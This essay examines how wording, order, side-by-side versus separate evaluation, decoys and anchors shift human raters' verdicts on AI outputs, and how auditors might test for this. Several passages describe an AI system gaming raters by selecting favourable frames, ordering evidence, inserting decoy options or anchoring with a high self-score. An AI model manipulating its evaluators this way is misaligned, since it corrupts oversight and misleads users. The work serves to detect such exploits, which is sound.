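The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez (2022) argues that some framing effects are rational even when a person knows that both frames describe the same thing. He thinks that when values conflict, a rational person should be able to look at the problem from several perspectives and compare what each one brings out. Suppose an AI system advises a manager to enforce a deadline against an employee who missed it while caring for a sick parent. A rater could see enforcing the deadline as treating all staff alike or as making no allowance for illness. Both descriptions are accurate, and each draws attention to a consideration that the other doesn't. A rater who changes their mind after considering the second may have come to understand the case better.

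Bermúdez applies this mostly to problems of self-control, fairness and cooperation, and does not use it to explain the disease problem. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, thinks Bermúdez could have gone further, because even some of the classic experiments may involve moral reasons. McKenzie and colleagues are sympathetic but think much work remains before anyone can attribute a particular framing effect to this kind of flexibility. Another commentator argues that a framing effect is rational only if people set their reference point rationally, but that they set it in a biased way.

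The most serious reply is Mandel's (2022) *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, which objects that Bermúdez gives only passing attention to whether alternative frames are equivalent in reference and meaning. Mandel thinks no valid inference about framing follows when they aren't. This suggests a dilemma for Bermúdez. If a frame supplies a new reason, the two versions differ in content, and the principle of description invariance never applied to them. If it supplies no new reason, it is unclear why the change of mind is rational. Bermúdez could answer that the reason was available under both descriptions, but the person failed to notice it under one of them.

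I don't think an auditor has to settle this.

The auditor can state the consideration openly in both versions and check whether the verdicts still differ. If they no longer differ, raters were probably responding to the consideration. If they do, something else about the wording is affecting them. Bermúdez's defence also applies best to people who have looked at a problem under several frames. A rater who sees only the frame that an AI system selected has had no chance to compare it with others.

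### Three rewordings of one argument

Most framing experiments change a phrase, but two versions of an argument can also differ in which facts they include. *Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* distinguishes equivalence framing, which presents the same facts differently, from emphasis framing, which selects different but equally true aspects of a topic. Fisher's example of emphasis framing is presenting climate change as either an environmental issue or a matter of social justice.

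Features of an argument that look like presentation are often part of its content. An example can be evidence that something is possible. "She took the drug and recovered" suggests a different sequence of events from "She recovered and took the drug". Putting a side effect in the first line signals that the writer considers it important. Stated confidence is part of a claim, so replacing "almost certainly" with "probably" changes the claim.

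Suppose an AI system writes:

> The town should order a new water pump now. The old pump is 22 years old, and most pumps of this model fail before they are 25. A new one takes four months to arrive. If the old pump fails, the dialysis clinic will lose its water and patients could die.

Here are three rewordings:

- Without a premise: "The town should order a new water pump now. The old pump is 22 years old, and most pumps of this model fail before they are 25. If the old pump fails, the dialysis clinic will lose its water and patients could die."
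- Without the warning: "The town should order a new water pump now. The old pump is 22 years old, and most pumps of this model fail before they are 25. A new one takes four months to arrive."
- In a different style: "The town ought to order a new water pump now. Its old one is 22 years old, and pumps of this model mostly fail before the age of 25. Delivery of a new one takes four months. Should the old pump fail, the dialysis clinic will have no water, which could cost patients their lives."

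The delivery time is a large part of the case for ordering now instead of waiting for a breakdown. Raters who follow the argument should accept it less often without that premise, so a fall in acceptance suggests they followed it. If acceptance doesn't change, raters may have assumed a delay anyway, or they may not have followed the reasoning.

The warning is the most emotional sentence, and a rewriter told to remove emotional pressure might well cut it. But if the clinic depends on the pump, the danger to patients is a good reason to act early. If acceptance then fell, that would show only that raters gave weight to possible deaths. To find out whether the alarming tone itself had an effect, an auditor should keep the fact and change the tone, for example by writing "A pump failure would interrupt dialysis, which can be fatal."

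Only the change of style is a test for an exploit, and even then acceptance could fall sharply because the new phrasing was harder to follow.

### Checking that a rewording is neutral

An auditor can begin by checking whether each wording entails the other. To do this, the auditor lists every claim in the original, with its stated level of confidence, and confirms that each follows from the rewording, then does the same in reverse. The version without the premise and the version without the warning both fail, because the original entails them but they do not entail the original. The change of style passes. Entailment is not enough, though, because a switch from "85% survive" to "15% die" would also pass.

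Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* explains that people can usually tell by inspection whether two wordings are logically equivalent, but that testing for information equivalence requires studying how speakers choose their words. A panel could do a small version of this study without rating the argument or knowing which version the AI system wrote. Its members would list any differences in content and then answer questions like those Holmes and colleagues asked about the journalist: which writer seems more confident, and which seems to favour the conclusion more? If their answers clearly lean towards one version, the wordings probably leak different information. The auditor could then state that information in both versions or try another rewording. Including some pairs in which one version lacks a premise would show whether the panel notices real differences.

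Having several people reword an argument independently helps to distinguish a weak argument from a clumsy rewording. If acceptance falls under only one of five rewordings, that rewording may be at fault, whereas a similar fall under all five suggests that the original argument is weak. This works only if the instructions are sound, since five people told to "tone it down" might all delete the warning about the clinic.

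Rewording in both directions can separate the effect of a style from the damage that rewriting does. The auditor has rewriters put the AI system's arguments into plain prose and put comparable plain arguments into the system's style. Let $s$ be the number of points that the style adds to acceptance, and $r$ the number that any rewriting costs. If both are the same for the two sets of arguments, the changes in acceptance are

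$$\text{AI style to plain: } -s-r \qquad\qquad \text{plain to AI style: } +s-r$$

If acceptance falls by 20 points in the first case and rises by 10 in the second, then $s$ is 15 and $r$ is 5. An auditor who made only the first comparison would attribute all 20 points to the style.

All these checks rely on human judgment at some point, and framing can affect that judgment too. A panel may answer differently depending on whether the auditor asks if two versions "say the same thing" or if they "differ in any way that matters". A second panel could check the first, but framing could affect its answers as well. The auditor can reduce the problem by asking the question both ways and recruiting panel members who disagree about the argument's conclusion. The panel will still miss a loaded phrase that every member takes for plain description.

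## How much do wording and order move human verdicts?

*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* cites a 1999 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of more than 40 experiments modelled on the disease problem. Across these, 63% of participants chose the certain option when the outcomes were worded as gains, and 41% did when they were worded as losses. That 22-point gap is less than half the one Tversky and Kahneman found among their students.

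If wording moves people only in the expected direction, as in Goldin and Reck's opt-in example, 41 of every 100 people would choose the certain option under both wordings, 37 would gamble under both, and 22 would change their answer. Without that assumption, anywhere from 22 to 96 people could change their answer and the totals would be the same.

### How reliable is the effect?

Most of this literature reports effects as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If choices split roughly evenly overall, $d$ converts to a gap in percentage points:

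$$\text{gap} \approx 100 \times \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2+4}}$$

Kühberger's first meta-analysis (1998), which covered over 100 studies and about 30,000 participants, found a $d$ of 0.31, or about 15 points. Steiger and Kühberger repeated and extended it in 2018 and found 0.52, or about 25 points, after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results. Such corrections usually lower an estimate, but this one raised it.

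A large replication avoids the problem because it counts every laboratory's results, whatever they were. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), tested 13 well-known effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. In the disease problem, they named the participants' own country and dropped the word "Asian" from the description of the disease. Framing was one of ten effects that replicated consistently, with a $d$ of 0.60, or about 28 points. Across the 13 effects, results generally differed little between online and laboratory participants, or between the United States and other countries. DeKay and colleagues (2022) varied what was at stake (human lives, money, animals or crops), the numbers, the probabilities and the layout, and still found an average gap of about 26 points.

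The effect is well supported for choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. The evidence for other kinds of framing is much weaker. In two meta-analyses of persuasive messages, the difference between stressing the benefits of acting and stressing the disadvantages of not acting was about 0.10, or 5 points. In 25 studies of food, positive wording greatly improved attitudes (0.82) but barely changed intentions (0.05). An AI system's argument for a conclusion seems closer to a persuasive message than to a pair of gambles, so 22 to 28 points is a poor estimate of the effect of rewording it.

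Raters also judge whether outputs are harmful or unfair, so moral judgment is a closer comparison. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. When one group saw the positive version and another saw the negative, the average effect was 0.50, or about 24 points. The effect was about the same for students and other participants, and not significantly smaller when no lives were at risk.

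However, small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the published record. McDonald and colleagues used trim-and-fill, a procedure that adds hypothetical missing studies until the pattern of results is symmetrical. Adding 93 of these lowered the estimate to 0.22, or about 11 points. The procedure can overcorrect if small studies found larger effects for some other reason, and the replication's 0.60 suggests it does for the disease problem. But about 85% of the effect sizes in one of McDonald and colleagues' comparisons came from that problem or a modified version of it. The evidence on other moral questions is much thinner, and an effect well below 0.5 on those questions would not be surprising.

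### Why the last piece of evidence can count for more

Order can matter even when every word stays the same. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) explains one way this could happen. A person holds an opinion $S$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts it after each new piece of evidence. When the person judges whether each piece supports or undermines a claim, the rule is

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\, s_k$$

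where $s_k$ is the strength of the new evidence, from −1 to 1. The weight $w_k$ depends on the current opinion. For supporting evidence it is proportional to $1 - S_{k-1}$, the room left to move up, and for opposing evidence it is proportional to $S_{k-1}$, the room left to move down. Evidence therefore has more effect on a person whose current opinion it contradicts.

A hypothetical juror begins at 0.5, then hears incriminating evidence of strength 0.6 and exonerating evidence of strength −0.6. Both constants of proportionality are 1, to keep the sums simple.

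$$\text{Incriminating first:}\quad 0.5 + 0.5(0.6) = 0.8, \qquad 0.8 - 0.8(0.6) = 0.32$$

$$\text{Exonerating first:}\quad 0.5 - 0.5(0.6) = 0.2, \qquad 0.2 + 0.8(0.6) = 0.68$$

The same evidence leaves the juror thinking guilt unlikely in the first case and likely in the second. With these constants, the gap between the two final beliefs equals the product of the two strengths (here 0.36), whatever the juror initially believed. A juror who followed Bayes' theorem would reach the same belief in either order, because the probability of two pieces of evidence occurring together does not depend on which one a person considers first.

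A recency effect is the extra influence of later evidence. In the model, it arises when people update after every item. This mechanism does not operate if they combine everything at the end.

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compares two language models with people from an earlier study by Wojciechowski and colleagues (2025). In that study, judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people in Poland read simplified versions of six real criminal cases, each with an incriminating half and an exonerating half. They rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10, either once at the end or after each half. The table shows the average final ratings.

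| | One rating, incriminating half first | One rating, incriminating half last | Two ratings, incriminating half first | Two ratings, incriminating half last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 4.00 | 5.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 4.24 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 4.75 | 5.35 |

People gave higher ratings when the incriminating half came last. The difference was 0.84 points (about 0.3 standard deviations) among people who gave one rating and 1.77 points (about 0.6) among those who gave two. Giving an interim verdict roughly doubled the effect of order, much as the model predicts. But order still mattered among people who gave only one rating, so they may also have been updating their judgments as they read.

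GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was about as sensitive to order as the people were. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was much less sensitive but still affected. An interim rating raised GPT-4o's final rating whichever half came first, which did not happen with people. This is a reason to be careful about using models in place of human raters.

Bessis and colleagues treat all this sensitivity as error, which seems right for a court file. But in ordinary writing the last point is often the conclusion or the latest news, so readers may take the order as a sign of what the writer thinks matters. An AI system that learned to put objections early and its best evidence last could benefit from this habit without adding any evidence.

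### Philosophers change their answers too

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether people trained to assess arguments are less sensitive to order by giving moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) tabulates their results. In one dilemma, participants judged whether a harmful act was morally equivalent to an omission. Reversing the order of the act and the omission changed the share who said yes by 12 percentage points among philosophers and 16 among non-academics.

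The results for general principles are more worrying. One principle holds that killing one person as a means of saving several is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. Among philosophers, 62% of those who read the side-effect cases first endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who read the other cases first. Among non-academics, the figures were 46% and 53%. All participants had read the same cases before answering, so none had less information. Among participants with doctorates in ethics, the gap between the two orders was 19 points, though it was not statistically significant.

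In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a second experiment that tested order effects and a version of the disease problem. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider variants of the scenario and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who reported expertise on the issue, or a stable opinion about it, were no less affected than the rest. Hiring expert raters and telling them to think carefully may therefore do little to reduce these effects.

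### Which of two answers a rater sees first

None of these experiments asked people to compare two AI answers, so they don't show whether raters favour the one on the left or the one they read first. A developer who places answers at random can measure this from ordinary preference labels. If raters pick the first answer 54% of the time, then being first instead of second raises an answer's chance of winning from 46% to 54% on average.

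Random placement prevents this preference from consistently helping one system's answers, though it makes individual labels noisier. It doesn't protect someone when an AI system writes them a list of options and chooses which to put first.

### From framing effects to unreliable judgment

In 2008, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used experiments like these to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from any other belief. As Demaree-Cotton sets out the argument, moral intuitions need independent confirmation if they form in circumstances that make them unreliable and we ought to know this. Framing effects make intuitions unreliable in many circumstances, and we ought to know that too, so intuitions in those circumstances need confirmation.

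Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step for the sake of argument, but she objects that a framing effect can be too small to make a belief unreliable. Eyesight is sometimes wrong, yet few philosophers conclude that nobody is justified in believing what they see. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45% chance of error would be too high, but he never calculated the actual chance from the experiments.

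Demaree-Cotton tried to estimate how often wording and order change people's verdicts. In one experiment, by Haidt and Baron (1996), a man lies to a buyer about whether his car is a model prone to breaking down. When participants read first about a buyer who was a stranger, 88% judged it worse to lie to a friend. When they read about the friend first, 66% did. From this 22-point difference, Demaree-Cotton infers that 78% of participants would have given the same answer in either order. Averaged over the significant effects she collected, about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same, which she thinks is probably good enough for a belief to be justified until someone finds a reason against it.

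McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, object that a difference between two groups does not show how likely a given person is to change their mind. In the car experiment, anywhere from 22% to 46% of people could have changed theirs, so Demaree-Cotton's 20% average is a minimum. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong agree in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that experiments comparing groups cannot settle the matter on their own, and they ran a study in which the same people responded to different frames.

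In other respects, Demaree-Cotton's average may make people's verdicts look less stable than they are. She left out experiments that found no significant effect, and many of those she included used strange dilemmas that few people have firm views about.

She also considers the effect of several frames on one judgment. If five frames each had an independent 20% chance of changing a verdict, the chance that at least one would change it is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. She knew of no experiments showing whether frames combine this way. The question matters more for an audit than it did for her, because an AI system's answer has a tone, an order, a length and a stated level of confidence, each of which could act as a frame.

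It is also unclear whether everyone follows the frame a fifth of the time or a fifth of people always follow it. Demaree-Cotton suspects the truth is somewhere in between. If a few raters accounted for most of the effect, a developer could find them and give their verdicts less weight, but replacing raters would not help if everyone were equally prone to it.

### Low average sensitivity can hide fragile items

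Suppose Demaree-Cotton is right that 20 verdicts in 100 depend on the frame. If the two frames turn up equally often by chance, about 10 of those 20 verdicts will be wrong, because the frames produce opposite verdicts on the same case and only one can be right. But if an AI system picks the frame, it can determine all 20. The error rate under chance framing therefore understates how many verdicts a system can determine by controlling the wording.

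The system can also choose what to write about and which argument to use, and some judgments are much easier to shift than others. Lanteri and colleagues (2008) asked participants about saving five people from a runaway trolley, either by diverting it towards one person or by pushing a man into its path. Diverting it was acceptable to 94% of those who considered that case first and 78% of those who considered it second. For pushing the man, the figures were 46% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance.

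An invented example shows how much selection could matter. Suppose an AI system can produce 1,000 flawed answers, and 30% of raters accept each of them in neutral wording. For 950 of these answers, the most favourable wording adds 5 points. For the other 50, it adds 45 points. The average gain is

$$\frac{950 \times 5 + 50 \times 45}{1000} = 7 \text{ points}$$

A developer who tests answers at random would find raters only slightly sensitive to wording. Suppose the system instead draws 50 answers at random, each in its most favourable wording, and submits the one that raters are most likely to accept. The chance that at least one of the 50 is fragile is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. In those cases, the developer sees an answer that 75% of raters accept but only 30% would accept in neutral wording. The raters are therefore much less reliable on the answers the system submits than on answers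 chosen at random.

Real raters may have no such group of highly fragile verdicts, and a real system would have to find it using a reward model that predicts approval imperfectly. But the experiments suggest where to look. Demaree-Cotton cites evidence that framing effects shrink or vanish when people hold strong attitudes, are personally involved, or are judging something extreme. She takes this as a reason to trust everyday moral judgments. By the same reasoning, the fragile verdicts would be on unfamiliar trade-offs and borderline cases, where raters have no firm view.

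This also limits the force of Demaree-Cotton's reply against the invariance test. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument requires framing effects to be common across moral judgment in general, but the test applies to verdicts on one output at a time. An output that loses most of its support when reworded therefore still fails the test, even if framing effects are small on average across other judgments.

### What weakens framing and order effects

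The political scientist James Druckman reported in 2001 that the framing effect disappeared when the certain option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". As in Kühberger's similar experiment, either the second frame or the second number could have made the difference. In 2004, Druckman gave some participants the opposing frame as well as the original, and had others discuss the problem in groups whose members had read different frames. Both greatly reduced the framing effects and often removed them.

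These results favour showing raters an opposing description, or having them talk to someone who has read one. But a test of sensitivity that shows raters both versions of an argument could greatly underestimate the effect on a user who sees only the AI system's version, because the raters may correct for the wording. Seeing both versions does not always remove the effect, as McKenzie and colleagues' survey with the modified disease problem showed.

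The evidence on whether careful thought helps is mixed. The systematic review cites work in which making people deliberate reduced framing effects, in contrast to Schwitzgebel and Cushman's result with philosophers. It also finds no consistent link between people's thinking style and their susceptibility, and only a small role for skill with numbers, so a developer probably can't screen out susceptible evaluators with a personality questionnaire or a maths test.

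Judging from the legal data, asking for one verdict at the end instead of a running score may reduce order effects. Telling people to keep an open mind until then may not be enough. In a study by Costabile and Klein (2005), jurors were more likely to convict when incriminating evidence came late, even though they had been told to withhold judgment until they had heard everything.

Instructions were no more reliable at reducing order effects in language models. Bessis and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to reason carefully narrowed the gap between the two orders by 0.32 points, but most of it remained. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating widened the gap by 0.39 points.

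## Why do people reverse their preference when options are shown side by side?

Even when the wording and order stay fixed, a verdict can depend on whether the rater has anything to compare an output with. People judge options side by side in joint evaluation and each one alone in separate evaluation. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) point out in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* that most real judgments fall between the two, as when someone who views houses one at a time still remembers the earlier ones.

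Unlike Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals between choosing and pricing, these reversals can occur when everyone answers the same question.

### Two dictionaries

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and planning to spend between \$10 and \$50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of about \$24 for the clean copy and \$20 for the torn one, but students who saw both offered more for the torn one. The evidence for a difference between the separate prices was weak (p = 0.1, so chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten). The evidence was much stronger that students who saw both dictionaries preferred the larger one, and that preferences reversed between separate and side-by-side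 viewing.

Hsee argues that preferences reverse because some features are hard to evaluate alone. Few students know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so neither 10,000 nor 20,000 means much without a comparison, whereas anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. When the dictionaries are side by side, students can see that one has twice as many entries, and they give the number more weight.

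Evaluability depends on what the rater knows as well as on the feature. Hsee and colleagues had 294 students each rate an applicant's academic potential from 0 to 10, based on a single score from an unfamiliar exam. The table shows the average ratings.

| What students knew about the exam | Score of 1,100 | Score of 1,200 | Score of 1,300 | Score of 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
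| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst is 1,100 and the best is 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

An extra 300 points on the exam raised the rating by 0.7 when students knew nothing about the scale and by 5.3 when they knew its range. Students who knew only the average mostly separated scores above it from scores below it. Similarly, raters who know what a typical AI answer looks like may be able to tell good answers from bad ones but struggle to tell good from excellent.

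Hsee also showed that telling people a feature's usual range can make a reversal disappear. He asked 202 students to price two CD changers. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% sound distortion, while the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. The changer with better sound got the higher price when students saw the two side by side (\$228 against \$204), but the lower price when they saw only one (\$212 against \$256). Other students also read that most CD changers have between 0.002% and 0.012% distortion. They offered more for the better sound both side by side (by \$36) and separately (by \$45). A developer who wants raters to notice a feature may therefore be able to describe its usual range instead of showing them a second output.

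### When less seems better

In the dictionary study, each option had an advantage, but Hsee (1998) found that people judging options separately can favour one that has none. They rated a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware above a set with the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact pieces and 9 broken ones, even though the owner of the larger set could throw away the broken pieces and still have more. When people saw the sets together, they preferred the larger one.

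List (2002), in *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, studied this problem in a market for sports cards, where people bid their own money. One bundle held 10 baseball cards, and the other held the same 10 plus 3 in poor condition that still had some value. Non-dealers bid \$4.85 on average for the smaller bundle alone and \$3.06 for the larger one alone. When the bundles were shown side by side, the larger one drew higher bids. The reversal was weaker among professional dealers.

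Alevy, List and Adamowicz (2010), in *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Non-Market Valuation?*, repeated the experiment at a card show in Florida but removed the labels on which a professional had graded each card's condition. A bid determined only whether a person won, not what they paid, so nobody gained by bidding more or less than the cards were worth to them. The average bids were:

| | 10 cards alone | 13 cards alone | 10 cards, side by side | 13 cards, side by side |
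|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-dealers | \$4.05 | \$1.82 | \$2.89 | \$3.32 |
| Dealers | \$3.52 | \$3.36 | \$3.21 | \$3.48 |

When dealers judged each bundle on its own, the 16-cent difference between the bundles could easily be due to chance. Alevy and colleagues suggest that experience gives dealers their own standard of comparison. This is more encouraging than the finding that philosophers were as prone to order effects as other people, though dealers may learn more from their mistakes because they lose money when they misprice a card.

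Bidders may also have taken three poor cards as a sign that the other ten were poor. This can't fully explain List's original result, because his bidders could see every card's grade and still bid more for the larger bundle when the smaller one was beside it. But it might help explain why the gap between the separate bids was larger without grades. Alevy and colleagues attribute the larger gap to evaluability, but their data fit either explanation.

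Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated Hsee's 1998 experiments with 403 participants in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*. A conference summary, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), reports that people favoured the lesser option in all three experiments when they evaluated the options separately, with effects ($d$) of 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 originally. It also reports weaker evidence for the expected preference for the larger option in joint evaluation. Separate evaluation does seem to make people prefer the lesser option, but comparing the options may correct this less reliably than the original studies suggested.

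### Which mode deserves trust?

The dinnerware and card examples support joint evaluation, because a person who sees both options has more information and can notice that one contains everything in the other. Alevy and colleagues also cite Kahneman's view that people notice changes more easily than absolute amounts. On this view, someone judging a single option lacks the cues that would prompt slower, more careful thought.

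However, Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) discusses an article in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that both ways of evaluating options can mislead. People can miss an important difference when they judge options separately, and they can exaggerate one that hardly matters in use when they compare them. For example, one of two televisions side by side in a shop may look brighter, though either would look fine at home.

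Hsee and Zhang (2004) use the term "distinction bias" for the tendency to exaggerate differences between options seen side by side. A replication by Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) gave mixed results. People who saw several outcomes together exaggerated how much happier an author would be after selling 160 copies of a book instead of 80, but they did not exaggerate differences in kind in the same way. If the same holds for AI outputs, raters who compare them side by side would be more likely to overvalue extra length or references than a difference in approach.

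A small model shows why a reversal can't reveal which mode is right. Suppose one option has an advantage truly worth $H$ on a feature that is hard to judge alone, and the other has an advantage worth $E$ on an easy one. People judging separately count the first advantage as $sH$, and people judging jointly count it as $jH$. Everyone counts $E$ correctly. The preference reverses whenever

$$sH < E < jH$$

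In the dictionary example, let the clean cover be worth \$6 and let $s$ be 0.2. If the extra entries are worth \$10 and people value them accurately when comparing ($j = 1$), people prefer the clean dictionary when they judge the two separately and the larger one when they judge them side by side. The joint verdict is correct. Suppose instead that the entries are worth only \$4, because the student will rarely look up an obscure term, and that comparison makes them seem worth \$8 ($j = 2$). People reverse their preference in the same direction, but the separate verdict is correct. An auditor who sees only the verdicts can't tell these cases apart.

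Sometimes there may be no correct verdict, because people have reasonable grounds for either preference. In a 1992 study by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, which Hsee and colleagues describe, people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them \$600 and the neighbour \$800, and the other gave each of them \$500. Side by side, 75% found the first more acceptable. When people rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split as more acceptable. Comparing the settlements drew attention to the extra \$100, whereas the unequal treatment was noticeable even when people saw that settlement alone.

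Alevy and colleagues also make a case for separate evaluation, since people mostly experience a policy in isolation once a government has adopted it. Users of AI systems also tend to read one answer at a time. This is a good reason to rate tone and readability one answer at a time, since a difference nobody notices when reading a single answer probably matters little to the reader. The same reasoning doesn't work for accuracy, because a user who never notices a missing warning can still be harmed by its absence.

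### Comparing AI answers or scoring them alone

Suppose a patient asks whether ibuprofen is suitable for a sore back. One answer is clear and friendly but doesn't mention that ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding in people who take blood thinners. A rater who sees only this answer may give it full marks, because nothing in it shows that a warning is missing. The omission is easy to see next to an answer that includes the warning. But if the second answer adds a table of stretches instead, the first answer also looks incomplete, even though the patient didn't ask about stretches.

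Hsee advises job candidates to seek an interview alongside a rival if their strengths are hard to judge alone, and to avoid one if their strengths are obvious. The same reasoning applies to a language model's answers. The developer chooses whether raters see them separately or side by side, and training on the raters' verdicts rewards the advantages that are visible in that format.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, compared side-by-side and separate evaluation, using language models instead of people as judges. They recorded which answer each of four models preferred in pairs of chatbot answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without trying to improve its substance. The rewrite reversed the judges' preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers side by side, but in only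 9% when they scored each answer alone from 1 to 7. The three kinds of rewriting had almost equal effects, and the larger judges were not consistently harder to sway than the smaller ones.

In a second test, the judges were supposed to assess only whether answers followed a set of formatting instructions. Both answers in each pair did so perfectly, which a program could verify. When the judges scored each answer separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs. When they compared the answers side by side, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs, despite having the option. A judge that has to distinguish between two equally good answers will tend to do so by their style.

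These results favour separate scores, with two reservations. First, a scorer who gives nearly every answer a 6 will rarely reverse a preference, just as a rater who accepts everything passes the invariance test. A low reversal rate is therefore a strength only if scores still fall when answers get worse, and Tripathi and colleagues note that separate scoring can miss subtle differences. Second, none of the judges were human. Tripathi and colleagues cite Bansal and others (2024), who found that ratings and rankings implied inconsistent preferences for both human and AI annotators, but that inconsistency doesn't show which method is easier to exploit. An auditor should expect human raters' preferences to depend to some extent on whether they score answers separately or compare them, but shouldn't assume the same ratio of 35 to 9.

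### Adding a worse answer

Adding a third option sometimes changes how people judge the other two. A decoy is an inferior option that makes a similar but better one more attractive. For example, a \$600 phone looks like a better deal next to a slightly worse phone that costs \$599, even if nobody buys the worse one. Someone with a fixed ranking of the first two options should not change it because of a third that they like less.

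In *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, Liu and He (2024) had crowd workers and several language models rate the credibility of web pages about COVID-19 treatments, some of them shown alongside a decoy. Decoys affected both groups, though they affected the models across more topics and conditions. Larger and newer models were generally better at telling credible pages from misinformation, but they were also more likely to rate misinformation higher when it appeared beside more conspicuous misinformation.

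This early result comes from a preprint about search results and covers models from 2024 or before. Tripathi and colleagues have since reported that language models' comparisons can depend on which other answers are in the set, which fits the same pattern but is also about models, not people. There is less evidence on how people judge AI answers. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017), an earlier psychology paper, found that adding a third option changed the reversal between joint and separate evaluation, so the number of answers a rater sees at once may also matter.

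Decoys matter most when an AI system supplies the whole list of options. Suppose a system is steering an evaluator toward plan X over plan Y. It could add a third plan that resembles X but costs more. Every statement about the three plans could be true, and the evaluator would still be comparing them side by side, as advocates of joint evaluation recommend. An auditor could check for this by removing the third plan and asking another group of evaluators to choose between X and Y.

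### What a reversal shows about an exploit

If two outputs differ in only a couple of known ways, a reversal between separate and side-by-side judging helps show which difference drove each verdict. In the dictionary study, the cover mattered most to people who judged one dictionary at a time, and the number of entries mattered more when people compared the two. Two ordinary AI answers differ in dozens of ways, so an auditor would have to build pairs that differ only in the features being tested.

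The feature that causes a reversal may still be relevant. A buyer has good reason to care about both the cover and the entries. If an answer scores well alone but loses to a rival, the rival may have won because it included a vital warning or because it was longer. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so the auditor has to decide from the answer's purpose whether the feature bears on its merit.

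Giving raters more information about the feature won't settle this either. In another of Hsee's experiments, students saw two televisions with "clarity" ratings of 90 and 40 and knew that higher was better, but not how much clearer the picture would be. Side by side, they offered significantly more for the one rated 90, even though its warranty rating was lower. An auditor who told raters that good answers usually run from 200 to 600 words might make separate and joint verdicts agree by teaching the raters to reward length in both.

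## How far do numeric ratings depend on anchors and on the other items rated?

Scoring answers separately avoids some of the problems of comparing them, but it requires raters to turn an opinion into a number. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number the person has just considered. Tversky and Kahneman described the best-known demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

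A simple measure of an anchor's strength divides the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors:

$$\frac{45-25}{65-10} \approx 0.36$$

If raters responded this strongly to a score that an AI system gave itself, raising the self-score from 5 to 9 out of 10 would raise the raters' scores by about 1.5 points. The real effect could well be smaller, because raters can read the output, while most of the participants probably knew little about the membership of the United Nations.

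### Two explanations of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman attribute anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move towards a plausible answer and stop too soon. People can also create their own anchor. High school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 512 when the sequence began with 1 and 2,250 when it began with 8, probably because students multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upward from there.

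Englich (2006) points out in *Blind or Biased?* that a person has no reason to adjust away from an anchor that already seems acceptable, so adjustment doesn't explain why such anchors affect ratings. Selective retrieval of evidence is a rival explanation that covers these cases. It holds that considering whether an anchor is right brings to mind reasons why it might be. A rater asked whether an essay deserves more or less than 9 out of 10 would think mostly of its strengths, and then score it with those strengths in mind.

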